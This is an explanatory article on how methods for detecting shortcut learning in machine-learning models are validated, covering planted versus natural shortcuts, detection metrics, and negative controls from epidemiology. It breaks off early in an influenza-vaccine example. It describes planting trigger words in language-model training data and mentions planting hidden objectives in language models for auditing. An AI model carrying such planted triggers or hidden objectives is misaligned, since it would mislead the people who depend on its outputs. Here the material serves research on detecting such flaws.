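# Validating shortcut detection methods when the true shortcut is unknown

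## What shortcuts are, how they are detected, and why unknown ones are hard to score

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical case. An engineer receives a trained neural network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs and that a hospital is about to use. The network's output depends on a hospital tag in the images, which correlates with the diagnosis in the training data. The engineer doesn't know about the tag. Accuracy looks fine on held-out images from the same collection because the tag predicts the diagnosis there too. Accuracy drops only when the network receives radiographs with other tags or none.

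Real networks have failed in much the same way. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a pneumonia detector that based its predictions on markers specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there. The obvious safeguard is to test on images from other hospitals, as Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) did in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest radiographs from three institutions. This external testing is useful, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, warned that it can miss a shortcut that also holds at the outside hospital. They found that COVID-19 models built using the approach of recent studies owed most of their performance to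 shortcuts.

Whether a feature is improper depends on the task and cannot be determined from the data alone. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) uses $F_{\text{relevant}}$ for the input features that should decide the answer for a given task. It defines a correlation between the label and any other input feature as spurious, however strong it is, and calls it a shortcut only if a model uses it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) instead defines a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that even a perfect correlation can be spurious. For example, a hospital tag that appeared on every arthritic knee image and no healthy one would predict arthritis perfectly but have no bearing on it.

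Their running example is a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Water in the background is spurious if the user wants to classify the bird itself, but relevant if the user wants to sort birds by habitat. Someone who knows the field therefore has to judge whether a feature is a shortcut. A radiologist can dismiss a hospital tag at once, but age is harder to judge. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, point out that age affects the risk of many diseases, so a model that uses it may be partly right to do so. In their dermatology data, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, and a model that ignored this could lose clinical information.

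### Availability and reliance

A shortcut can be present in the training data without affecting the model. It is *available* if the data contain it and some model could learn it. A model *relies* on it if its output changes when the shortcut changes and everything relevant to the task stays fixed.

Suppose a training set contains radiographs of 500 arthritic and 500 healthy knees, and a tag appears on 450 of the arthritic ones and 50 of the healthy ones. Guessing from the tag alone is right 90% of the time, so the shortcut is available, and we can calculate this from the data before training a model. If we then train networks A and B on these images, we can test whether each relies on the tag by erasing it from an arthritic radiograph without changing the knee. If A's probability of arthritis falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while B's stays at 0.9, only A relies on the tag.

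In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found this pattern in text classifiers. They selected ten surface features that predict a label in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained two standard language encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, on the data and then removed the features through small edits meant to keep the meaning. BERT's predictions depended on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa's on six. Neither model relied on the feature that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, even though the odds of the associated label were about ten times as high with that feature as without it (odds ratio 10.01).

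Results are similar for medical images. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) skewed its training data so that an attribute such as sex or age correlated with the diagnosis. This hurt performance on unskewed test data for every attribute except the presence of a pacemaker.

Correlation with the label is evidently only part of what decides reliance. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made synthetic images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and found that an image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour predicted the label less well. (They call this ease of extraction "availability", which is a different matter from whether the data contain the shortcut at all.)

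Finding the feature inside the model also does not show that the model uses it as a shortcut. Brown and colleagues compared chest X-ray models from which a second model could predict the patient's age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age when the training data was balanced by age, and by 47% when age was correlated with the diagnosis.

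### The main families of detector

A detector is any method, automatic or used by a person, for identifying which shortcuts a model relies on. Most belong to one of six families, which differ in their output and in how much the user must already suspect about the shortcut.

Feature attribution scores how much each pixel or word contributed to one prediction, usually shown for images as a heat map. Users can run it without specifying a suspected shortcut, but someone must still recognise what the map highlights. Adebayo and colleagues advise that confirming a suspicion requires an image that contains the suspected signal. A variant, spectral relevance analysis, clusters many heat maps to separate a model's decision strategies, but Delzer and Bender found that it struggled with complex features and very small minority groups.

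Concept tests measure how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as "hospital tag", and give a score for each concept and class. The standard version, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), requires the user to define each concept and scores no others. A newer method, in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), removes that requirement for one type of image network by automatically picking out internal concepts that drive a class but seldom occur with it.

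Training-example ranking takes one prediction and returns the training examples that most influenced it. Retraining the model without each example in turn is usually too slow, so practitioners use influence functions. These estimate how the prediction would change if one example counted slightly more in training (*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, 2025). The user doesn't have to name a suspected shortcut, but does have to work out what the top-ranked radiographs have in common. The method in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) helps by also marking the influential region of each training image.

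Slice discovery finds "slices", groups of similar examples on which a model has unusually high error. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual steps: turn each image into a vector, compress the vectors, cluster them, and rank the clusters by how badly the model does on them. The user names nothing in advance and interprets the slices afterwards, although some recent tools, such as *CB-SLICE* (2026), describe them by concepts. Slice discovery will tend to miss a shortcut that holds throughout the validation data, because it causes no errors there.

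Counterfactual editing changes the input and records how the output changes. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces an editor that adds a finding named by the user to a real chest X-ray, and the result is a shift in the predicted probability of each disease. Adding one finding shifted the predictions for all the others tested. Some of these shifts may be legitimate, because the editor often drew in an enlarged heart when the user had asked for something else. Other methods, such as the one in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), search for a small change that flips the predicted class, so the user doesn't have to name a suspected shortcut.

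In an audit by a language model, the language model proposes the candidate shortcuts. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that receives an image model and a target such as "teacher", proposes attributes that might matter, generates or edits images to test them, and returns a description in plain language. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses no agent. It captions a set of images automatically and lists the things that appear unusually often or unusually rarely among the images a model ranks highest for a query. Both approaches are limited to shortcuts that can be described in words. Ravuru and Srivastava, who also took candidate features from a language model, required each one to be a short executable test on the text, and they concede that this rules out shortcuts of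 topic or style.

### True and false reports

Each potential shortcut falls into one of four cells, depending on what the model does and what the detector reports.

| | Model relies on it | Model does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reports it | True report (*a*) | False report (*b*) |
| Detector does not report it | Missed shortcut (*c*) | Correct omission (*d*) |

Sensitivity is the share of the shortcuts a model relies on that the detector reports, *a*/(*a* + *c*). Precision is the share of the detector's reports that prove correct when checked, *a*/(*a* + *b*). The usual false-alarm rate, *b*/(*b* + *d*), is not well defined here because there is no limit to the number of features a model does not rely on, so *d* has no natural size. Evaluators can instead count whole models or datasets. They build null cases, which are designed to contain no shortcut of the tested kind, and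 the false-alarm rate is the share of null cases in which the detector reports a shortcut.

*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tests a detector on planted shortcuts, which the evaluator puts into the data or model in order to know the right answer. The classifiers learned four of the five planted correlations. The detector clearly identified three of those four, but for the other, the sound of wind, it returned only a continuous sound. It raised no false alarm on models that had learned no shortcut. Sensitivity is 3/4 or 4/4, depending on whether "continuous sound" counts as a hit for wind, and the evaluator should fix that rule before seeing the results. The denominator is four because the classifiers never learned the fifth correlation, so the detector was correct not to report it.

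Natural shortcuts, which a model learns from its ordinary training data without anyone intending it, have no such answer key. Suppose a detector makes eight reports on a deployed model. At first all four cells are empty, and the evaluator knows only that the top row adds up to eight. Checking each report on the model, by erasing the tag or its equivalent, fills the top row. If six reports hold up, precision is 0.75. The bottom row stays empty, so the evaluator can't calculate sensitivity, which is 6/(6 + *c*), where *c* is the number of shortcuts the detector missed. Sensitivity is 1 if the detector missed none, 0.5 if it missed six and 0.1 if it missed 54, and the eight reports look the same in each case. The evaluator also can't calculate the false-alarm rate until somebody builds null cases.

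A partial list of known shortcuts can mislead too. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their pipeline on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, where annotators had also marked eight demographic identities. The pipeline selected ten features that recovered six of the eight identities, a score of 6/8 if the annotators' list is the answer key. Three of the ten features had no counterpart on the list: derogatory language, interjections and frequent second-person pronouns. Strict scoring would count those three as false positives, yet both models' predictions shifted when edits removed the features, sometimes several at once. Derogatory language is arguably part of what "toxic" means, so a moderator might not call it a shortcut, and editing the text can't settle whether it is one.

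### Three claims about a detector

"This method detects shortcuts" can mean that it confirms a shortcut somebody already suspects, finds one nobody suspected, or finds most of the shortcuts a model relies on. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

The X-ray study by Olesen and colleagues includes an example of confirming a suspected shortcut and a possible example of discovering a new one. Models that detect a collapsed lung often rely on chest drains, the tubes used to treat it, as earlier papers had reported. The researchers had labels for drains, so they could count them in each slice, and the counts were consistent with that shortcut. For a different condition, atelectasis, they had no particular shortcut in mind. They looked through the best and worst slices, noticed ECG cables, and labelled samples of 100 images by hand. Among patients without the condition, cables appeared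 in 95% of the sample from the worst slice and 10% of the sample from the best. This is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the model relies on the cables, because nobody removed them to see whether the predictions changed.

Success at confirming a suspected shortcut does not carry over to discovering an unsuspected one. Adebayo and colleagues found methods that could detect a visible shortcut only when the user knew what to look for. A single verified report of an unsuspected shortcut is enough to show that discovery is possible. Li and colleagues offer some candidates, including that CLIP, a widely used image encoder, recognises teachers by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. It is debatable how unsuspected these were, because researchers have documented background shortcuts for years and a language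 model has presumably been trained on text about them.

A claim that a method finds most shortcuts is harder to support, because it requires knowing *c*. Li and colleagues tested their agent on 130 models with 18 types of planted reliance, so they knew what it missed, but they drew those types largely from documented weaknesses. Parent and colleagues checked 15 of their associations on a second set of photographs and found the same direction in 14. This is evidence about precision, but it doesn't measure how many shortcuts they missed. Empty results are also hard to interpret. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched one part of a benchmark of human preferences between AI answers, none of 95 candidate features survived their statistical tests. They could not tell whether the data held no surface shortcuts or only ones their tests could not represent. Distinguishing these possibilities requires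 evidence from outside the detector, such as a negative control, which is a test where a sound model should show no association, so any association reveals bias.

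## Testing a detector on planted shortcuts

An evaluator who plants the shortcuts knows which ones a detector missed, so they can calculate its sensitivity directly. Most published tests of detectors work this way. Their results hold for the planted shortcuts, but it is much harder to tell what they imply about natural ones.

### The procedure

A test with planted shortcuts has five steps:

1. The evaluator contaminates the training data by adding a signal to the examples of one class, such as a hospital tag on every hand radiograph of a child before puberty. Another copy of the data stays clean.
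2. The evaluator trains models of the same design on each copy, preferably several with different random seeds.
3. The evaluator verifies reliance by adding the signal to new examples. The contaminated models' predictions should change and the clean models' predictions should not.
4. Someone who doesn't know what the signal is, or which models rely on it, runs the detector and records its reports.
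5. The evaluator scores the reports against the answer key, using a matching rule fixed in advance.

A detector could lose points for not reporting a planted shortcut that the model never learned, so the test needs a check that the model learned it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a strict version of this check on text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted nonsense words into some of the training texts and made those words determine the label. They also built test sets in which the same rule always held. Models trained on the contaminated data scored at least 99.7% on these test sets, so they had learned the rule. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label.

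Evaluators who use real recordings or photographs must use a looser check. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* compares a classifier's recall on clips with and without the accompanying sound. For liquid sounds, which were paired with female speech in the training clips, recall fell from 0.847 to 0.579 when the speech was absent. For dogs paired with clocks, recall barely changed (0.791 and 0.797), so there was no clock shortcut for the detector to find.

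### Visible and invisible signals in radiographs

Adebayo and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. In one task, a model had to sort hand radiographs into five stages of bone development, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers planted one of three signals in the images of a single class: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a slight blur of the background. They ran similar tests on knee radiographs and photographs of dogs.

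To verify reliance they defined a spurious score. For a signal $c$ planted in class $j$, and a model $f$ that returns a class, it is

$$\text{score}_{c,j}(f) = P\big[\,f(x \text{ with } c \text{ added}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

Suppose a model assigns 200 clean radiographs to classes other than pre-puberty. The evaluator adds the tag to all of them, and the model now classifies 180 as pre-puberty, which gives a score of 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as defective if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. A model whose highest score was 0.5 would be neither, so the test doesn't cover moderate reliance.

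They then compared explanations from the two groups of models. For heat maps they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. There are three main measures:

- The known-signal measure compares a defective model's heat map, on an image with the signal, to an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
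- The cause-for-concern measure compares a defective model's map with a normal model's map on images without the signal. This represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and happens to have no tagged images. If the maps look alike, nothing will alert the user.
- The false-alarm measure compares a normal model's map with a defective model's map on images that do contain the signal. High is bad, because the normal model then appears to rely on something it ignores. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for a defective one.

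For bone age, the results for four standard attribution methods were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known signal, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

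The first two rows show that all four methods highlighted the tag moderately well or better and that none did so for the blur, although the models relied on both. Guided backpropagation was the best method for the tag and the worst for the blur. In the last row, the maps partly highlighted the tag even in models that ignored it, which is a problem for anyone using heat maps to confirm a suspected shortcut.

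The cause-for-concern row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, but on their own scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean that the defective and normal models produced rather different maps on clean images. The table has no baseline for two normal models trained from different seeds, whose maps might differ just as much. A user with only one model also wouldn't notice a difference, because they would have no normal model to compare it with.

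The other two types of explanation did no better on unknown signals. TCAV, the concept test, detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them specifically. When they tested only legitimate concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of defective and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. Training-example ranking returned more tagged images for a defective model, but only if the user started from a tagged image. The researchers also tried proposing concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. This isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

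### What users concluded from the explanations

Similarity between heat maps is only a stand-in for what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and left the other group blinded. The median ratings were:

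| Explanation shown | Normal model, blinded | Defective model, blinded | Normal model, told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Blinded users gave defective models a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, these users doubted the models but did not reject them. The median fell below 3 only among users who saw TCAV scores and knew about the possible signals.

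With SmoothGrad or TCAV, blinded users rated defective models one point lower than normal ones, so it is slightly too strong to say that none of the methods worked. A hospital that investigated every model rated below 4 might find that difference useful. With training-example ranking, users gave both defective and normal models a 3, so their doubt had nothing to do with the defect. A rating also doesn't show whether the user found the shortcut or merely disliked the look of the explanation.

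### Whether explanations contain information that users miss

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute both the measures and the conclusion. They applied the measures to artificial heat maps whose quality they controlled. On cause for concern, ideal maps, which highlight exactly what the model uses, scored 0.991, and maps of pure noise scored 0.996. On the known-signal measure, ideal maps scored 1.000 and noise scored 0.965. These measures barely separate perfect explanations from noise, so they are not much use for ranking real ones.

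Adebayo and colleagues had considered this problem and estimated that two random images have a similarity below 0.00023. The two papers probably scaled the noise differently, since two faint random patterns can score as nearly identical on the index. If so, the thresholds for "weak" and "high" similarity depend on implementation details. This objection applies less to the contrast between tag and blur, because both figures come from the same setup.

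Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the user with a neural network classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple pictures of geometric shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type to predict which type of model produced each explanation. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 models of each type, where 0.5 is chance. This measure separates noise maps, which scored 0.512, from ideal maps, which scored 0.823.

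On real heat maps, accuracy was 0.72 to 0.83 for one set of pictures and 0.99 to 1.00 for the other. It stayed near 1.00 in the second set even for images from an unrelated class with no planted signal, where a person would see nothing wrong. Training-example ranking scored 0.68 to 0.89, and concept extraction scored 0.57 to 0.74. The researchers conclude that explanations contain substantial information about shortcuts that people often can't perceive.

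This is good evidence that the information is there, but not that anyone can detect an *unknown* shortcut, which was the original objection. The classifier learned from 140 models labelled as defective or not, and every defective one had the same planted signal as the models in the test. The engineer with one arthritis model has no such collection and could build one only if they already suspected the tag. Cardozo and colleagues attribute the result to a classifier "with sufficient prior knowledge".

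The evaluator could address the objection by training the classifier on models with planted squares and stripes, then testing it on models that rely on noise. If accuracy stayed well above 0.5, the classifier could detect at least one kind of shortcut it had never seen. The published scores come from training and testing on the same kind of shortcut.

### Small changes to a shortcut can reverse the results

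Bastings and colleagues show how narrowly a result can apply. They planted three types of shortcut in movie reviews and online comments. In the simplest, a single nonsense word determines the label. In the second, the word counts only if a companion word also appears in the text. In the third, the order of two words determines the label. Filippova and Ebert's (2022) summary of the work, also titled *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which is labeled 0 because "zeroa" comes first. For the two-word shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single nonsense words into other texts without changing the labels, so that models couldn't treat one strange word as a clue.

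The detectors were attribution methods. If the shortcut has $k$ words, precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring words that belong to it. A method that finds only one word of each two-word shortcut scores 0.5.

On an LSTM, an older type of text network, the method "gradient times input" had a precision of 1.0 for one-word shortcuts in all three datasets. When the shortcut required a second word, precision fell to 0.76 on short reviews and 0.35 on long ones. On BERT, the method's precision was low throughout, from 0.29 to 0.59. A simpler method, which uses only the size of the gradient, did better on BERT, with a precision of 0.87 to 1.0, but reached only 0.50 to 0.56 on the LSTM's two-word shortcuts.

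An evaluator who had tested only one-word shortcuts on an LSTM would have picked a method that does badly on BERT. Each model was trained only once, so small differences mean little, but these differences are not small. Filippova and Ebert advise repeating the whole protocol for shortcuts that don't consist of particular words, such as those based on syntax.

### Complete knowledge of a model's blind spots

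A model trained on real photographs with a planted signal may also have natural shortcuts that the evaluator doesn't know about. If the detector reports one of these, the evaluator can't tell whether the report is false. The audio study had this problem. The researchers had removed laughter from an applause classifier's training data, and the detector reported "crowd noise" for that classifier. When they checked the clips behind the report, 21 of 30 had crowd-related labels, so the supposedly clean classifier may have had a natural shortcut.

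Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoid the gap by generating every image themselves. Their framework, SpotCheck, tests slice-discovery methods. They call a slice that a model gets wrong a blind spot. Shortcuts can produce blind spots, but so can other faults, so SpotCheck tests shortcut detection only indirectly.

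Each of the 100 synthetic setups has its own dataset of coloured shapes, and the model's task is to say whether a square is present. A setup has one to three blind spots, each defined by five to seven features, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. The researchers gave every training image in a blind spot the wrong label. The trained models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and close to 0% inside them, so they had no other large groups of errors.

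A method returns $K$ groups of images, $\hat\Psi_1, \dots, \hat\Psi_K$, and the model has $M$ true blind spots, $\Psi_1, \dots, \Psi_M$. A returned group belongs to a blind spot if at least 80% of its images lie inside it. The method has discovered a blind spot if the groups that belong to it jointly contain at least 80% of its images. The two scores are

$$\text{discovery rate} = \frac{\text{number of blind spots discovered}}{M}$$

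$$\text{false-discovery rate} = \frac{\text{number of groups that belong to no blind spot}}{K}$$

The discovery rate is sensitivity applied to blind spots, and the false-discovery rate is one minus precision. Suppose a model has two blind spots of 100 images each, and a method returns three groups of 50. One group has 45 images from the first blind spot, and another has 40 of its other images. Both groups belong to the first blind spot and together cover 85 of its 100 images, so the method has discovered it. The third group has 20 images from the second blind spot, which is too few to belong to it. The method has discovered one of the two blind spots, so the discovery rate is 1/2. One of the three groups belongs to neither blind spot, so the false-discovery rate is 1/3.

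Plumb and colleagues tested three published methods and their own, PlaneSpot. They also tried to plant blind spots in photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and relaxed both 80% thresholds to 50% for those photographs.

| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic | False-discovery rate, synthetic | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
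| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

All four methods did much worse on photographs despite the easier thresholds, and the ranking of Spotlight and Domino reversed. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating the synthetic results as estimates of real performance. They put more weight on two trends that appeared in both settings. The methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them, and most methods were worse at finding narrowly defined ones.

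The low false-discovery rates also need careful interpretation, because the calculation leaves out setups where a method discovered nothing. In the other setups, it counts only as many of the top-ranked groups as the method needed for its discoveries. The researchers did this because they had deliberately allowed more groups than necessary, but a user who works through all ten groups could meet many more false ones. The researchers couldn't calculate a false-discovery rate for the photographs because they didn't know the models' natural blind spots.

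Plumb and colleagues also tuned each method's settings on 20 further synthetic setups with known answers. This helped the methods, since performance varied a lot with the settings, but nobody auditing a deployed model can tune them this way.

### Planted and already-named shortcuts are still the usual test

Recent work still relies mostly on planted signals. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to every recording labelled "happy" in a dataset of emotional speech. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025) added a spike to the first point of every series in one class. A paper on removing shortcuts, *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), planted small squares and faint noise in skin photographs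 and chest X-rays to imitate hospital tags and differences between scanners. Researchers now plant hidden objectives in language models for much the same purpose.

Other evaluations use natural shortcuts that are already known. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) combines planted artefacts with familiar ones in skin images, such as coloured plasters near benign lesions and rulers beside malignant ones. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) starts from known sensitive attributes. Ravuru and Srivastava count it as a success that their pipeline independently rediscovered two established biases of text models, towards negation words and towards overlap between the two input sentences. Rediscovery is better evidence than finding a planted tag, because nobody designed the shortcut to be easy to detect. But the language model that proposed the candidates was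 probably trained on text describing both biases, so the rediscovery may not have been independent.

In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), Müller, Roschmann and colleagues tested their method mostly on known shortcuts, such as the backgrounds in the waterbird photographs. They also report one they believe was new. In a dataset of lemon photographs, close-ups tended to be labelled "bad quality" and distant shots "good quality". Their method examines the data, so this finding shows that a classifier could use zoom level as a shortcut, but not that any particular classifier did.

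Slice discovery methods can be tested on existing benchmarks with known error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses a public one with 886 settings. Its main scores are of the same type as precision at 10, the score used in *CB-SLICE*. Precision at 10 matches each true slice to the most similar returned slice, then measures the share of the returned slice's top ten images that belong to the true slice. Despite its name, it doesn't penalise false reports, so a method that returns one correct slice and 19 meaningless ones can score 1.0. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers prefer it to recall because slices can split or merge, which makes recall depend heavily on the matching rule. *HiBug2* (2025) states that error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard evaluation.

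### How planted shortcuts differ from natural ones

Planted shortcuts tend to be stronger than natural ones. The coughs raised the classifier's area under the ROC curve for "happy" speech from 0.761 to 0.943, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Checking that the model learned the shortcut then removes many of the weaker cases. Ibarra and colleagues planted their spike in 40 datasets, found a clear effect in 24, and scored their detector only on those. It found the right class in 19 of them (79%). Scoring only those datasets is correct for measuring sensitivity to shortcuts the model learned, but it gives little evidence about how well the detector works when a model relies on a shortcut only slightly.

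Weaker planting methods often fail to produce all the intended blind spots. When Plumb and colleagues flipped each label in a blind spot with a probability of 50%, the model had all the intended blind spots in only 36 of 50 setups. With a probability of 30%, this happened in 5 of 50, and when they left the blind spots out of the training data, it happened in none. They therefore kept mislabelling every image in a blind spot, though they admit this is an unlikely cause of natural blind spots. They leave open whether planted and natural blind spots differ in ways that matter to a detector.

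One remedy is to vary the strength of the planted shortcut and report the detector's sensitivity at each level. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* partly does this by adding a coloured patch to a varying share of the dog images in a training set. At each level, it measures how much the model relies on the patch and how well the attribution method locates it. As the share rose, the model became less accurate on ships with a patch and on dogs without one.

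Planted shortcuts are also easier to see and locate than natural ones may be. An evaluator who pastes a tag on an image knows exactly which pixels it occupies, and anyone can see it. Natural shortcuts may have no definite location. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found signs that the shortcuts in models trained on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, are spread across many regions of the image, but adds that this is not certain. Natural shortcuts can also be mixed up with the real evidence, whereas a planted tag can be removed without altering that evidence. When Müller and colleagues varied the feature that encoded a patient's position in COVID-19 X-rays, the appearance of the lungs could change with it.

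Models probably also have more than one natural shortcut, but many tests plant only one per model. Plumb and colleagues found that detection methods did worse when a model had several blind spots than when it had one, partly because the methods tended to merge several into one report. A user who acted on the merged report might fix one fault and leave the others in place.

### From planted to natural sensitivity

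If sensitivity depends on the kind of shortcut, a score on planted shortcuts has to be reweighted before it says anything about natural ones. Let $s_k$ be the detector's sensitivity to shortcuts of kind $k$, measured by planting them, and $w_k$ the share of natural shortcuts that are of that kind. Overall sensitivity is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Take a detector that finds 95% of visible tags and 20% of diffuse signals such as blur or scanner noise. If 30% of natural shortcuts are visible and 70% are diffuse, then

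$$S = 0.30 \times 0.95 + 0.70 \times 0.20 = 0.425$$

This detector would score 0.95 on a benchmark of only tags and 0.575 on one with equal numbers of each kind. All three figures are correct for their own mix of shortcuts, but only 0.425 applies to natural ones.

The calculation assumes that a detector finds a natural shortcut as often as a planted one of the same kind, which requires defining the kinds narrowly. "Shortcuts that consist of words" is too broad, since adding a companion word lowered one method's score from 1.0 to 0.35. Sensitivities measured on an LSTM also can't be used in a calculation about BERT. The definitions must also account for differences in strength and number, or the sensitivities measured on planted shortcuts will be too high.

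The sensitivities are also only estimates, each based on 20 planted models. The detector found 19 of the 20 models with tags (0.95) and 4 of the 20 with diffuse signals (0.20). The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.75 to nearly 1 for the tags and from about 0.06 to 0.44 for the diffuse signals.

The weights are harder to obtain, because nobody has a representative sample of natural shortcuts. Counting published shortcuts would overstate the share of visible ones, which people notice more easily. Suppose 30% of natural shortcuts are visible and 70% are diffuse, but researchers are four times as likely to notice and publish a visible one. Then 63% of published shortcuts would be visible, and the estimated overall sensitivity would be 0.67 instead of 0.425. Without good weights, it is more honest to report a range. If the evaluator can say only that between 40% and 90% of natural shortcuts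 are diffuse, overall sensitivity lies between 0.275 and 0.65.

Some natural shortcuts will be of a kind that no evaluator has planted. Call their share $u$. The detector might find none of them or all of them, so if $S$ is the sensitivity for the kinds that evaluators did plant, overall sensitivity lies between

$$(1-u)\,S \quad\text{and}\quad (1-u)\,S + u$$

With $S = 0.425$, the interval is 0.34 to 0.54 when $u = 0.2$ and 0.21 to 0.71 when $u = 0.5$. Its width is always $u$, however many tags the evaluator plants. Planting a missing kind of shortcut would narrow the interval, but someone has to think of that kind first.

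## How negative controls expose hidden bias in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a problem similar to the one that planted shortcuts don't solve. When they study whether an exposure, such as a vaccine or a pollutant, causes an outcome, the association in their data may come partly from something nobody measured or thought of. They can reveal such a bias without measuring its source by using a negative control, which means repeating the analysis with a pair of variables that can't be cause and effect.

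### An unmeasured common cause

The best-known source of bias is a confounder, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. Suppose frail people are less likely to get an influenza vaccine and more likely to die that winter. Vaccinated people would then have a lower death rate even if the vaccine did nothing. Researchers who have measured frailty can compare equally frail people. If they haven't measured it, collecting more data of the same kind makes their estimate more precise without removing the bias.

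Researchers often draw such assumptions as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here the arrow from vaccination to death represents the effect they want to estimate. Two more arrows run from frailty, one to vaccination and one to death. Vaccination and death are therefore connected both directly and through frailty, and the observed association combines the two routes.

A negative control isolates the route through frailty. A negative-control outcome takes the place of the real outcome, and a negative-control exposure takes the place of the real exposure. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate their two conditions for a valid control:

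1. There is no causal link. The exposure does not cause the control outcome, or the control exposure does not cause the real outcome.
2. The control has a shared bias structure, which means that the same hidden sources of bias affect it and the variable it replaces.

In the graph, frailty has arrows to both the control outcome and the control exposure. There is no arrow from vaccination to the control outcome or from the control exposure to death. Being struck by lightning would make a poor control outcome because, although the vaccine can't affect it, frailty presumably has little effect on it either. It would show no association with vaccination however biased the vaccine study was.

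### A control outcome: deaths before the influenza season

An influenza vaccine can't prevent influenza deaths when no influenza is circulating. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) used this fact to test earlier reports that vaccination greatly reduced deaths among older people. The researchers followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared the vaccinated with the unvaccinated before, during and after each influenza season. A relative risk below 1 means the vaccinated group did better.

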